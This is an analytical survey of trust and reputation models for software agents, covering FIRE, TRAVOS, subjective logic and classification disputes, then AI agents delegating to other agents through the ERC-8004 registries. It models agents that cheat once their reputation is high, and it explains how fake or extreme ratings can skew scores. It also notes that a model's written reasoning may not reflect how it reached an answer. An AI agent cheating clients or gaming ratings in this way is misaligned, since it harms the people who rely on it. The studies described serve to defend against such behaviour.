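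FIRE's method of judging witnesses works if a supplier's quality is fairly steady, but not if each promise is either kept or broken. Suppose B keeps half its promises, and C honestly reports one that B kept. If B then breaks its promise to A, the ratings differ by 2 and C gets −1, as if it had lied. Honest witnesses would get −1 about half the time, so FIRE would often ignore them. TRAVOS handles this case better because it compares a witness's reports with a series of outcomes. But Huynh criticizes TRAVOS for recording only success or failure, so that it can't distinguish a slightly late delivery from no delivery.

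In the simulated market, where honest ratings never differed by more than 0.5, the credibility check worked well. When every witness exaggerated, buyers did well at first because good suppliers still had the highest ratings. But even good suppliers fell short of what witnesses had reported about others, so buyers switched to worse ones. Eventually buyers relied only on their own dealings. Buyers also kept their gains high when liars told the truth 25% or 75% of the time. SPORAS had no such check and did much worse when witnesses exaggerated.

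When testing references, Huynh let each dishonest buyer favour up to four suppliers and, in some tests, disparage all the others. Buyers with FIRE's references and credibility check did better than SPORAS buyers except when all referees were extreme liars of the second kind. Moderate exaggeration was harder to detect than gross exaggeration. When fewer than half of the witnesses or referees were dishonest, buyers did about as well as in an honest market.

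### Competing appraisers

Researchers usually test their models in simulations they design themselves. Fullam, Klos and colleagues proposed a common test in *A Demonstration of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, a competition in which agents appraise paintings. Each agent knows more about some artistic eras than others. Clients pay for appraisals, and more accurate agents attract more clients. An agent can pay a rival for its opinion of a painting, or for reputation information about another rival. The rival being paid may lie in either case. The agent with the most money at the end wins.

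Seventeen agents entered the 2006 competition, and five reached the final. The winner was IAM, from a Southampton team that included the main designers of TRAVOS and FIRE. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, report how the finalists divided their spending:

| Agent | Rivals' opinions | Producing opinions | Reputation | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | 59% | 41% | 0% | $131,583 |
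| Neil | 7% | 92% | 1% | $103,023 |
| Frost | 32% | 68% | 0% | $102,577 |
| Sabatini | 39% | 61% | 0% | $101,411 |
| Joey | 0% | 100% | 0% | $92,479 |

IAM relied heavily on rivals' opinions about paintings but judged the rivals entirely from its own dealings with them. After each round it compared their opinions with the paintings' true values. It used this record to decide whose opinions to buy and how much weight to give them. It stopped dealing with an agent if it was more than 95% sure that the agent was lying. It received 10,601 opinions from Sabatini, whose errors were small, and only 888 from the other three finalists combined. Two of those three sent very inaccurate opinions.

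A reputation report cost $1, compared with $10 for an opinion and the $100 that a client paid. IAM still didn't buy any, for two reasons. With only five agents in a game, it could deal with every rival in every round and soon knew them all. The rules also didn't define what a reputation score meant. One agent might report the variance of a rival's errors and another the standard deviation, so a score of 10 could mean typical errors of about 3 or about 10.

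IAM beat Neil by 28%, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for. If agents had paid for every opinion, IAM would have beaten Neil by only 4%, and Frost and Sabatini would have come last. Teacy and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the official scores wrong, since some of the extra opinions may have been unsolicited. Neil's result shows that an agent could do well while buying very little from others.

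The 2007 competition was a better test of reputation because each game had 25 to 50 agents, too many to meet regularly. Lewis (2007) reports in *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* that IAM won again, this time by 50%. Teacy suggested that a larger population gave IAM more chances to find reliable partners. That explanation is about finding good partners rather than asking others about them, and Lewis doesn't report whether IAM bought reputation information in 2007.

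The competition results are compatible with Huynh's because the settings differed. His buyers met one supplier at a time out of 100 and suffered a loss from each mistake, whereas IAM could cheaply test all four rivals in every round. Fullam (2007), in *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems*, likewise concludes that the advantages of experience and reputation depend on the environment, including how many chances an agent has to gain experience.

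### When reports do harm

Even honest reports can mislead A if it counts the same deals twice. Suppose A fully believes C's report of 16 kept promises and 4 broken ones, and agent E then repeats C's figures as its own. TRAVOS counts these as another twenty deals, so the standard deviation of A's estimate falls by a quarter although A has learned nothing new. Comparing E's reports with later deals wouldn't expose the problem, because E's copied figures would be as accurate as C's.

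FIRE can count one first-hand rating twice, although Huynh argues that it avoids double counting because it uses only first-hand ratings. If E has signed a reference for D and A also asks E as a witness, FIRE counts E's rating once as certified reputation and once as witness reputation.

Collusion is harder to detect if the colluding agents are honest most of the time. C could report truthfully on suppliers it has no interest in, build a good record for accuracy, and then lie about its partner D. TRAVOS would give the lie as much weight as an honest report, because it measures C's accuracy over all its reports in the same band, whichever supplier they concern. A would find out only after ordering from D, and a single bad deal would barely lower C's accuracy.

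A report may also concern a different kind of promise. TRAVOS and FIRE both judge each kind separately, but no set of categories captures every difference between deals. C may have ordered ten standard bolts from a supplier next door, while A wants ten thousand made to its own design and shipped abroad, yet both would record the result under "delivery". A would discover the mismatch from its own later deals, but only after paying for them.

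Finally, asking takes time and sometimes money. TRAVOS limits both by having A ask only when its confidence is low, but this rule doesn't account for whether the answers could change A's choice. If A is sure that every other supplier keeps fewer than half its promises, it should order from B without asking anyone, even if it doesn't know whether B's rate is closer to 0.6 or 0.9.

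## How surveys sorted the same models into trust and reputation

FIRE and TRAVOS both combine buyer A's own record with other agents' reports, so either could be called a trust system or a reputation system. Several surveys classify such models, but they disagree on many of them. Some classify them by the evidence A collects, others by the score the model produces, and others by how A uses that score.

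### Where each survey draws the line

*A Survey on Reputation Systems for Artificial Societies* (Balke, König and Eymann, 2009) classifies models by the evidence they use. According to Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, its rule is that a model that uses no witness reports is usually a trust model, and one in which agents exchange information is a reputation model. For example, if agent A judges supplier B only by the eight promises out of ten that B kept, A is using a trust model, but adding witness C's report to the same calculation makes it a reputation model.

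The rule is easy to apply, but TRAVOS is awkward to classify because an agent using it consults witnesses only when its own record is too short. A newcomer and an experienced buyer could run the same program, but only the newcomer would consult witnesses.

Jøsang separates trust systems from reputation systems mainly by whose view the score reflects. A trust system produces the relying agent's own view of a target, while a reputation system produces a public score that reflects the view of the whole community. He adds that trust systems explicitly follow chains of trust from agent to agent, which reputation systems usually ignore or include only implicitly. Trust systems also start from subjective opinions, such as "D is reliable", whereas reputation systems start from ratings of specific events, such as one late delivery.

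eBay's feedback score is a reputation system on all three counts, but many other systems are mixtures. A's private record of B gives a subjective score, yet it involves no chains and starts from specific events. EigenTrust gives each peer a single public score but calculates it by following chains. Jøsang concedes that some systems combine elements of both kinds and are hard to classify.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir decline to divide models into trust and reputation because they see no clear consensus on the difference. They call Balke and colleagues' rule "very questionable". In their view, trust implies a decision to rely on someone, so a trust model has to specify how an agent makes that decision. A program that only gives B a score of 0.75 isn't a trust model, but it would become one if it also had A order from the highest-scoring supplier whenever that score was above 0.7.

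### Six models, three sets of labels

Three older models show how much the choice of rule matters. Stephen Marsh's 1994 model, one of the first in the field, uses only A's own dealings. It multiplies A's general trust in B by the usefulness and importance of the deal, and A cooperates if the result is above a threshold. In Schillo and colleagues' model, A calculates the fraction of observed encounters in which B acted honestly, and can ask other agents for their results. In Sen and Sajja's model, A asks other agents whether a target is good or bad, then follows a set procedure to pick a partner.

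Pinyol and Sabater-Mir compiled these labels, partly from earlier surveys whose schemes they extended to newer models:

| Model | Designers' own label | Label based on use of witness reports | Does it specify a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Trust | Trust | Yes |
| Mui and colleagues | Reputation | Reputation | Yes |
| Sen and Sajja | Reputation | Reputation | Yes |
| Schillo and colleagues | Trust | Reputation | No |
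| FIRE | Both | Reputation | Partly |
| Repage | Reputation | Reputation | No |

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir count a model as a trust model if it has a "yes" in the last column. Marsh's model is therefore the only one that every scheme counts as a trust model and nothing else. Sen and Sajja's model gets the label "reputation" twice and then qualifies as a trust model, but this isn't really a contradiction, since a program can both collect reports and decide what to do with them. Schillo and colleagues call their model a trust model, but it fails both surveys' tests, and this disagreement is harder to explain.

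Some entries are also doubtful. The table lists Mui and colleagues' model as reputation only, although their paper's title includes both trust and reputation. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir credit the model with a way of making decisions, but their own summary describes only how it estimates the chance of success.

FIRE is rated "partly" because it gives each supplier a value and a reliability but does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir illustrate the problem with two agents, one with a value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1, and the other with a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. However, the buyers in Huynh's experiments with FIRE did use a crude decision rule, comparing only the values.

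Surveys are inconsistent even in how they treat witness reports. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list Sierra and Debenham's negotiation model as using witness reports, but class it as a trust model under Balke and colleagues' rule. They list LIAR, a model for detecting lies in agents' messages, as using no witness reports, but class it as a reputation model. In their own comparison, Herzig and colleagues describe LIAR as collecting recommendations from an agent's neighbours.

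In another survey, *A Classification of Trust Systems*, Ries, Kangasharju and Mühlhäuser (2006) avoid the dispute by applying "trust system" to all six models they compare, including ReGreT, which Jøsang calls a reputation system. They find an explicit decision rule in only two of the six, Marsh's model and one from the SECURE project. SECURE designed an electronic purse that pays automatically if the calculated risk is below one threshold, refuses if it is above a higher one, and asks the user in between.

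The labels "trust" and "reputation" remain unsettled. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* treats reputation-based models as one of ten categories of trust model and puts EigenTrust in that category. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still cites a survey that Jøsang co-wrote in 2007 for the distinction between trust and reputation.

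### Finding a mechanic

Jøsang's trust systems combine functional trust, which is trust in someone's work, with referral trust, which is trust in someone's recommendations. In his example, Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who recommends a mechanic called Eric. Eric has serviced Bob's car well several times, so Bob has direct functional trust in Eric. Bob has often shown Alice that he knows about car maintenance, so she has direct referral trust in him. Together, these two kinds of trust give Alice indirect functional trust in Eric, although she has never seen his work.

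If Bob doesn't know a mechanic, he can ask Claire, who recommends Eric. Alice then needs referral trust in Bob, Bob needs referral trust in Claire, and Claire needs functional trust in Eric. The last link in a chain of any length has to be functional trust, and all the earlier links have to be referral trust.

The subject also has to match. If Alice trusts Bob only to look after her child, his opinion of Eric's garage is no use to her. If she trusts his advice on car repairs in general, she can accept his recommendation of someone to change a wheel, because that is part of car repair. But she couldn't safely rely on a friend who knows only about wheels to recommend someone to rebuild an engine.

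In Jøsang's own method, called subjective logic, Bob and Claire's recommendations take the form of opinions. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Ries and colleagues give the formulas for turning a record of r successes and s failures into an opinion:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Supplier B kept eight promises and broke two, which gives a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. If A counts half of the uncertainty in B's favour, the expectation is 9/12, or 0.75, the same as the beta estimate. For a stranger such as supplier D, the uncertainty is 1 and the expectation is 0.5. Like the counts that TRAVOS witnesses report, an opinion shows how much evidence supports it. If Bob and Claire both send Alice an opinion about the same mechanic, she discounts each one according to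 how much she trusts its sender and then combines them.

Jøsang calls this a trust system because the result is Alice's own view of the mechanic. Bergstra and Burgess would call the recommendation a reputation, since it is a valuation that one agent passes to another. Balke and colleagues' rule makes the system a reputation model, because Alice and Bob exchange information. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir wouldn't yet call it a trust model, because Alice still needs a rule for choosing a garage. Ries and colleagues confirm that decision making isn't directly part of subjective logic.

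Jøsang's system still involves checking promises, because Bob judged Eric by the repairs Eric had done for him, and Alice judged Bob by the advice he had given her. Each direct link depends on a private record like the one A keeps on B, and reports connect the links.

### Beliefs about a goal

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's idea that trust implies a decision comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone, who describe trust as the "mental counter-part of delegation". In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, A must have a goal before it can trust B. If A doesn't need bolts, it can predict that B will ship them to somebody without trusting B to do anything.

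The logic of Herzig and colleagues keeps the core of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, A's belief that B is able and willing to ship. The full theory also requires A to believe that relying on B is better than not relying on it, that B will stick to its intention, and that B is confident it can do the job. In this theory, reputation is one source of these beliefs, along with A's own experience, observation, reasoning and stereotypes, so a good reputation is evidence that can lead to trust.

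Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust from how certain A is of its beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × (intention × persistence)

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the roads are open. Suppose A's certainty is 0.9 for opportunity, 0.6 for ability, and 0.9 for intention and persistence together. The degree of trust is 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if B were able but less willing (0.9 for ability, 0.6 for intention and persistence), or if B were able and willing but a strike reduced opportunity to 0.6.

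A should respond differently in each case, for instance by arranging other transport during a strike. But the degree of trust doesn't show which case A is in, and neither does the single probability that Castelfranchi and Falcone rejected, so A has to keep the separate beliefs as well as the degree of trust.

The multiplication has other problems. It assumes that the beliefs are independent, although a supplier that doubts its own ability is probably less likely to intend to take the order. It also penalizes ignorance. If A knows nothing about D and sets all four factors to 0.5, its degree of trust in D is only 0.06, compared with a beta estimate of 0.5. Splitting one factor in two would lower the result again, even though A had learned nothing about D.

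The list of beliefs has remained more influential than the formula. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study of language models, is based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory because the theory covers both the emotional and cognitive sides of trust.

### The same rope in a drill and a fire

A degree of trust can take any value between 0 and 1, but A either places the order or doesn't, and the degree of trust alone can't determine which. Jøsang illustrates this with an old rope. Suppose people think the rope has a 70% chance of holding. Using it in a fire drill means accepting a 30% chance of a fall with no benefit. In a real fire, they may have only a 10% chance of surviving if they wait, so using the rope is much the better choice. Reliability trust is 0.7 in both cases, but they have decision trust in the rope only in the real fire.

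In Jøsang's full definition of decision trust, the agent has "a feeling of relative security" even though things could end badly. Decision trust also depends on what is at stake, protections such as contracts and law enforcement, and the agent's attitude to risk. The example of escaping a fire by rope fits this definition poorly, unless "relative security" only means feeling safer on the rope than in the building.

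Few models calculate decision trust. Jøsang describes one by Manchala from 1998 that doesn't measure trust directly. It uses a grid that plots the cost of a transaction against the other party's history, and each cell specifies whether the agent should verify every transaction or go ahead without verification. As transactions get more expensive, the other party needs a better history for the agent to skip verification.

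Jøsang and Lo Presti instead calculate what fraction of its capital an agent will put at stake. If p is the probability of success, G is the gain factor and λ is a constant of at least 1, one possible rule is

fraction at stake = p^(λ/G)

With B's estimate of 0.75 and λ set to 10, A would risk 24% of its capital if the gain factor were 2 and 56% if it were 5, even though its expectation of B is the same in both cases. But under this rule A always risks something when success is possible, so the rule can't produce the flat refusal of the fire drill. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory can, because it sets a limit on acceptable damage. If failure would exceed that limit, A refuses, however unlikely the failure is and however large the reward.

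Marsh's model mixes A's expectation of B with A's decision to rely on B. It multiplies trust by importance, so A's trust in B rises when an order matters more, even though B is no more likely to deliver. *MITRA* separates a trust belief, a trust intention and a trust act. A can believe that B is reliable and still be reluctant to depend on it. A can also disregard B's bad record and place an order to give B a chance to improve.

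*Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024) describes a logic in which designers can choose what supports the decision to trust. In one example, a customer requires three conditions before trusting, one about beliefs, one about reputation and one about policy, so reputation is again an input to the decision.

### "I trust you despite your bad reputation"

People can sensibly say that they trust someone despite a bad reputation, so definitions of trust and reputation should allow this to be true. Jøsang adds that the trust and the reputation must concern the same matter. If B has a bad reputation for paying its debts but A trusts it to ship bolts, the two don't conflict.

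Jøsang's own definitions pass the test because A's private view of B can differ from the public score. Wu and Konstantinidis's definitions also pass, and they include trustworthiness, the objective quality that makes someone deserve trust. Herzig and colleagues' definitions pass because a group can hold a belief about B that A, a member of the group, doesn't share.

Mui and colleagues' formulas fail because they make A's trust in B an estimate of B's reputation. Under these formulas, "I trust you despite your bad reputation" would mean only that A's estimate is too high. Their concept of reputation is closer to Wu and Konstantinidis's concept of trustworthiness.

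Balke and colleagues' rule applies to whole models, so whether A's own opinion of B can be separated from B's reputation depends on the model. Marsh's model has no place to record what others think of B. FIRE first keeps A's own ratings separate from the witnesses' ratings, then combines them into one value. Repage can represent both a good image of B and a bad reputation.

Under Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's definition, "A trusts B" can be true for two very different reasons. A may rely on B because its own record of B is good. Or A may agree with B's critics but order from B anyway, because every other supplier has closed and a factory is about to stop. A decides to rely on B in both cases but expects to be let down in the second, and the word "trusts" doesn't distinguish between them.

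### Choosing a line for the job

Balke and colleagues' dividing line is the most useful for working out what could go wrong. If agents exchange reports, a designer has to deal with lies, collusion and double counting. If they don't, the main difficulty is that A must risk something to learn about each new supplier. The line works better for sorting individual pieces of evidence than whole models, since most models use both exchanged reports and an agent's own experience. Used this way, it nearly matches the distinction between checking promises oneself and using beliefs that circulate among others.

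Jøsang's contrast between a private and a public score matters most to someone running a marketplace. A public score can deter cheats because every customer sees it, but for the same reason anyone who manipulates it can mislead every customer at once. His other two criteria are better treated as separate facts about a system, because often a system counts as trust by one and reputation by the other.

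Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's question is the right one for an engineer whose agent has to place orders by itself, since the agent can't use a score without a rule for acting on it. But reserving the word "trust" for models with such a rule seems a mistake, because it would exclude a program that estimates B's reliability perfectly and leaves the choice to its owner. It is clearer to say whether a model has a decision rule.

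A European research project called eRep, whose scheme Pinyol and Sabater-Mir also describe, sorted models without relying on the words "trust" and "reputation". It used four groups: agents that judge only from their own experience, agents that also use reports, outside agencies that apply objective standards, and outside agencies that pool users' opinions. Marsh's model is in the first group, eBay is in the last, and the other five models in the table are in the second. The groups show where the evidence comes from and who does the calculation. However, two marketplace models ended up in all four groups because their published descriptions didn't make clear how they worked.

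## Proposals for AI agents that hire other agents

AI agents built on language models can hire other agents to search data, write code or handle payments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for this kind of hiring in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Like Jøsang, they separate a public record from a private view. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the relying agent sets for a given task.

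### A threshold for each task

Suppose supplier B, now an AI agent, has completed 950 of 1,000 tasks as promised, a success rate of 0.95. Buyer A has two jobs to fill, tidying a product list and sending payments. If A requires a success rate of at least 0.8 for the first and 0.99 for the second, it hires B for the product list but not for the payments.

Tomašev and colleagues don't give a formula for the threshold, but if success is worth G to A and failure costs L, A breaks even when the probability of success is L / (G + L). If each successful job is worth $10 to A and a botched list costs $40 to fix, the threshold for the list is 40/50, or 0.8. A payment to the wrong account costs $990, so the threshold for the payments is 990/1,000, or 0.99. With B's record, A can expect to gain $7.50 on the list and lose $40 on the payments.

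Checking B's work can change whether A should hire it. If A could catch every wrong payment before it was sent, for $3 per job, it could expect to gain $6.50 by hiring B for the payments too. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to delegate only work that somebody can check. If a job is too subjective or expensive to check, the agent should keep splitting it until each part can be checked.

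They also define trust as the relying agent's degree of belief that the other agent can do the task as intended and within its stated limits. Higher trust has opposite effects under the two definitions, because a stronger belief makes A more willing to hire B, while a higher threshold makes A less willing. When they write that higher trust reduces the cost of monitoring, they must mean the belief.

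### How to keep the record

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to build a reputation:

- **A permanent ledger.** It records whether an agent finished each task, met its deadline and kept to its limits, how much it spent, and how good the client thought the result was. Nobody can alter old entries, but an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.
- **Signed credentials.** Other agents vouch for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. These resemble FIRE's references, and an agent can likewise choose which ones to show.
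- **Measures of behaviour.** An agent earns scores for explaining its reasoning clearly and following safety rules. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so a clear explanation may be misleading.

In their scheme, checks of an agent's work contribute to its reputation. After A verifies B's work, A signs a receipt recording the task, date and specification, and B adds it to its public history. If B hires a subcontractor, B must check the subcontractor's work and pass signed evidence to A. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly checked the subcontractor's, and holds B responsible for the whole result. Burgess's Downstream Principle would also make A responsible for choosing B.

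An agent with a strong reputation works with little intervention, while a new or doubtful one faces spending limits and compulsory oversight. For sensitive work, such as healthcare, even an agent with a strong reputation gets access only for the length of the task, and a person may have to approve it. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its access at once. This could stop an agent that has gone wrong, but a competitor could also use false complaints to shut down an honest one.

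Tomašev and colleagues propose all of this but report no experiment. They find that existing protocols lack much of what the proposal needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has no built-in way to handle reputation. Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find and message each other, accepts a task as complete without further verification.

### The temptation to spend a good name

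Giving B more freedom as its reputation improves also gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep working honestly or cheat once and restart with a damaged reputation or a new identity. In the model, reputation has a level, which is how favourable the ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Both attract business, so customers entrust more to an agent as its record grows.

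In a simplified case, suppose B earns $100 a week, and cheating would cut that to $20 a week for ten weeks before its earnings recovered. Cheating would then cost B $800 in lost earnings. B does better to stay honest if customers entrust it with $500 at a time, but to cheat if they entrust it with $2,000. If B could rebuild its reputation in two weeks, it would lose only $160 and would do better to cheat even for $500.

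B could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. In the last case, a deposit of $400 would raise the cost of cheating to $560, enough to protect the $500. But honest agents would also have to tie up money in deposits, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this can change how much effort the agents put into their work. Gatta and colleagues base their results on theory and numerical examples, not on trials with AI agents.

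The model suggests a limit on the freedom that Tomašev and colleagues would give reputable agents. A should let B handle more only while B would lose more by cheating than it could gain. A high reputation score doesn't show that this condition holds, because B's loss also depends on how quickly it could start again under a new name. On eBay, sellers with new names get slightly lower prices. For software agents, creating new names can also be automated.

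### The ERC-8004 registries

Developers have already built part of a public record for AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for agents from different organisations that have no prior reason to trust each other. It has three registries:

| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it |
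|---|---|---|
| Identity | An agent's number, its owner and a link to a description of its services | Anyone can register an agent, and its owner or appointed operators manage the entry |
| Reputation | Ratings, with optional labels and a link to details | Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | The result of a check on one piece of work, from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or operator requests a check, and only the validator they name can answer |

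In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorized its client to leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. Requiring authorization would have kept out strangers who had never hired B, but it would also have let B authorize fake clients and decide who could criticize it.

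*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that the standard was still a draft in September 2026. The standard's identity and reputation registries had been running on Ethereum since January and had spread to more than twenty networks. The designers had withdrawn the validation registry, which checks agents' work, from the official release to rework it, so developers who need checks have to arrange them with outside providers.

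### Checking a job or rating an agent

Suppose B calculates how much weight a bracket can carry. A validator repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and gives the work a score of 100. This helps A decide whether to use that result. If C instead gives B a good rating for an earlier job, A learns something about how B might perform, but not whether the bracket figure is right.

A validator can repeat the job, after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports dishonestly. It can also confirm that B ran its program on hardware that proves which code it executed, or check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer. The last two methods show where an answer came from but not that it is correct. If the model miscalculates the load, the proof will still be valid. Repeating the job works for a calculation but not for a task like designing an attractive logo, where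 clients' opinions are the evidence that matters.

B also chooses its own validator, so A has to decide whether to rely on that validator, just as it does with a witness. B's validation results can also form a reputation over time, since the proposal includes a function that averages them. This reputation would be based on checks of B's work rather than on clients' opinions.

Validation and reputation records can overlap. One developer in the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, describes software that sends the result of a single check to both registries. If A combined the two records without noticing this, it would count the same check twice.

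*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a related standard, covers security checks on registered agents, including their code, web applications and wallets. An agent could pass all of these checks and still do poor work.

### Claims, proofs and deposits

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six things that agent protocols can rely on. Each leaves A with a different risk:

| Basis | What it gives A | What can still go wrong |
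|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential | The issuer may be careless, or may be B itself |
| Claim | B's own description of its identity and skills | B may exaggerate |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about B or its work | The proof may not cover what A cares about |
| Stake | A deposit that B can lose | B may gain more by cheating |
| Reputation | Feedback from others | Witnesses may lie |
| Constraint | Limits on what B can access or do | B may do bad work within the limits |

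Proof lets A check B directly, as in a trust system. Reputation and third-party credentials let A use what others believe about B. Stake gives B something to lose if it fails, and constraint limits the damage B could do, so both can help even when A knows almost nothing about B.

A2A relies heavily on agents' own claims about their skills, which they advertise on "agent cards". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to authorize and cap an agent's spending, but, as Tomašev and colleagues note, it can't verify the quality of the work. ERC-8004 adds reputation, and would add proof and stake if validation returns. An agent could combine all of these. For example, agent A might find agent B through its card, read its ratings, cap its spending and hold the payment until a validator approves the result.

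### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ERC-8004 so far, found little in the reputation registry that A could safely use. It covers records from three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 agents registered there were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

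The three networks held about 155,000 ratings. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On BSC, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid for services without attaching a receipt. Only 6.2% of them had ever made the type of transfer that such payments usually require.

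Individual entries show how little a score can mean. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), from the day after the registries opened, gives an agent 100, with a comment that its business model lacks detail and its project discloses too little. Another entry shown by QuickNode gives an agent 80 and praises the way "they've standardized agent interactions", but doesn't mention any job.

The numbers also measure different things. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry can average whatever ratings a user selects, and it accepts enormous positive or negative values, so one rating can produce any average an attacker wants. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

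(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to 0. By contrast, if the registry recorded only kept and broken promises, one false report against an agent with 1,552 successes would lower its beta estimate by less than 0.001.

Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one. If D had four ratings averaging 80, four fake ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one fake rating was enough for the median agent. The median cost of adding a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating that might protect or attract such business.

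To look for fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first put money into each reviewer's wallet. They flagged groups of reviewers with a common source, which included 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. A common source doesn't prove that one person controls a group, because a platform might fund its customers' wallets. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

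Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found a similar lack of activity on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no feedback from clients, and registered agents rarely rated one another. Readers replied that much of the agents' work may happen outside the blockchain, which the study didn't cover. That could explain why ratings are so rare, but it doesn't make the existing ones more reliable.

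### How the designers respond

The registry's designers warn in their drafts that one party can create many identities to inflate a score. They therefore never meant users to rely on a plain average of all ratings, and they expect other services to judge the reviewers. Singh explains that the registry has no official score because participants in the early discussion feared that a single number would encourage monopoly and manipulation. Users can instead choose reviewers they know, or accept only ratings with a payment receipt.

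This reasonably defends the registry as a place to store evidence, but A must still do most of the work of evaluating that evidence. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for judging reviewers didn't yet exist. If A counted only ratings with receipts, roughly 700 of Base's 122,798 ratings would remain, in a network with 28,592 rated agents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a scale for each label, use medians or trimmed averages, and limit each reviewer's influence. They would also require evidence of a real transaction, make influence more expensive when more money is at stake, and group reviewers by source of funds. Some developers have already adopted fixed scales or their own scoring methods, but these help only the people who use their software.

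Requiring payment receipts would stop strangers from rating agents they had never hired. But B's owner could still pay B from a second wallet, get the money back as B's income, and use the genuine receipt to post a fake review. The owner would lose only the transaction fees, so receipts work best together with a check on who controls the paying wallet.

### Updates, sales and copies

A human supplier rarely changes suddenly, but B's owner can quickly replace the model that runs B. Suppose the new model completes only 12 of its first 20 tasks. The beta estimate is still 0.94 if A adds these results to the old record of 950 out of 1,000, but 0.59 if A counts only the new tasks.

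After an update, A could count the old record as, say, ten tasks, which gives an estimate of 0.70. Discarding the record after every update would be too strict, since many updates are minor and the owner, tools and instructions may stay the same. But A can make this adjustment only if it knows that the model has changed. Ethereum's later draft does not require the registration file to include a field for the model, and a participant in the discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, asked whether there was any way to ensure that agents behave consistently. Singh warns users that feedback from last month describes the agent as it was then.

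*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, its wallet and its permitted tasks, as well as its past behaviour. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes a way for an agent to remain the same agent when its model or server changes. The agent keeps its memory and a versioned body of software, with a record of its lineage, and only one successor is authorised to continue as that agent. The paper also cautions that a continuous identity doesn't make every action safe.

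These two proposals suit different uses of a record. To predict how well B will do its next job, A needs to know which model did the earlier ones. A record meant to deter B's owner from cheating has to survive model updates, or the owner could escape a bad reputation by changing the model. A registry could serve both purposes by keeping one identity for B and a separate history for each version.

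Owners can also sell an ERC-8004 identity along with its ratings, so a buyer could use someone else's good record to cheat. Singh therefore advises users to check for changes of owner. Even without a sale, an agent can escape part of its record because each blockchain keeps its own registry. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link the registries, points out that an agent on five blockchains has five unrelated identities, each with its own reputation.

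If B's owner runs fifty identical copies of B with the same instructions and tools, A can learn about one copy from the work of the others. But if each copy has its own registration, each looks like a newcomer, and the owner can drop any copy that gets bad ratings.

Copies are less useful as independent witnesses or validators. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having several agents check a result and rewarding those that give the majority answer. If five validators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though they all agree.
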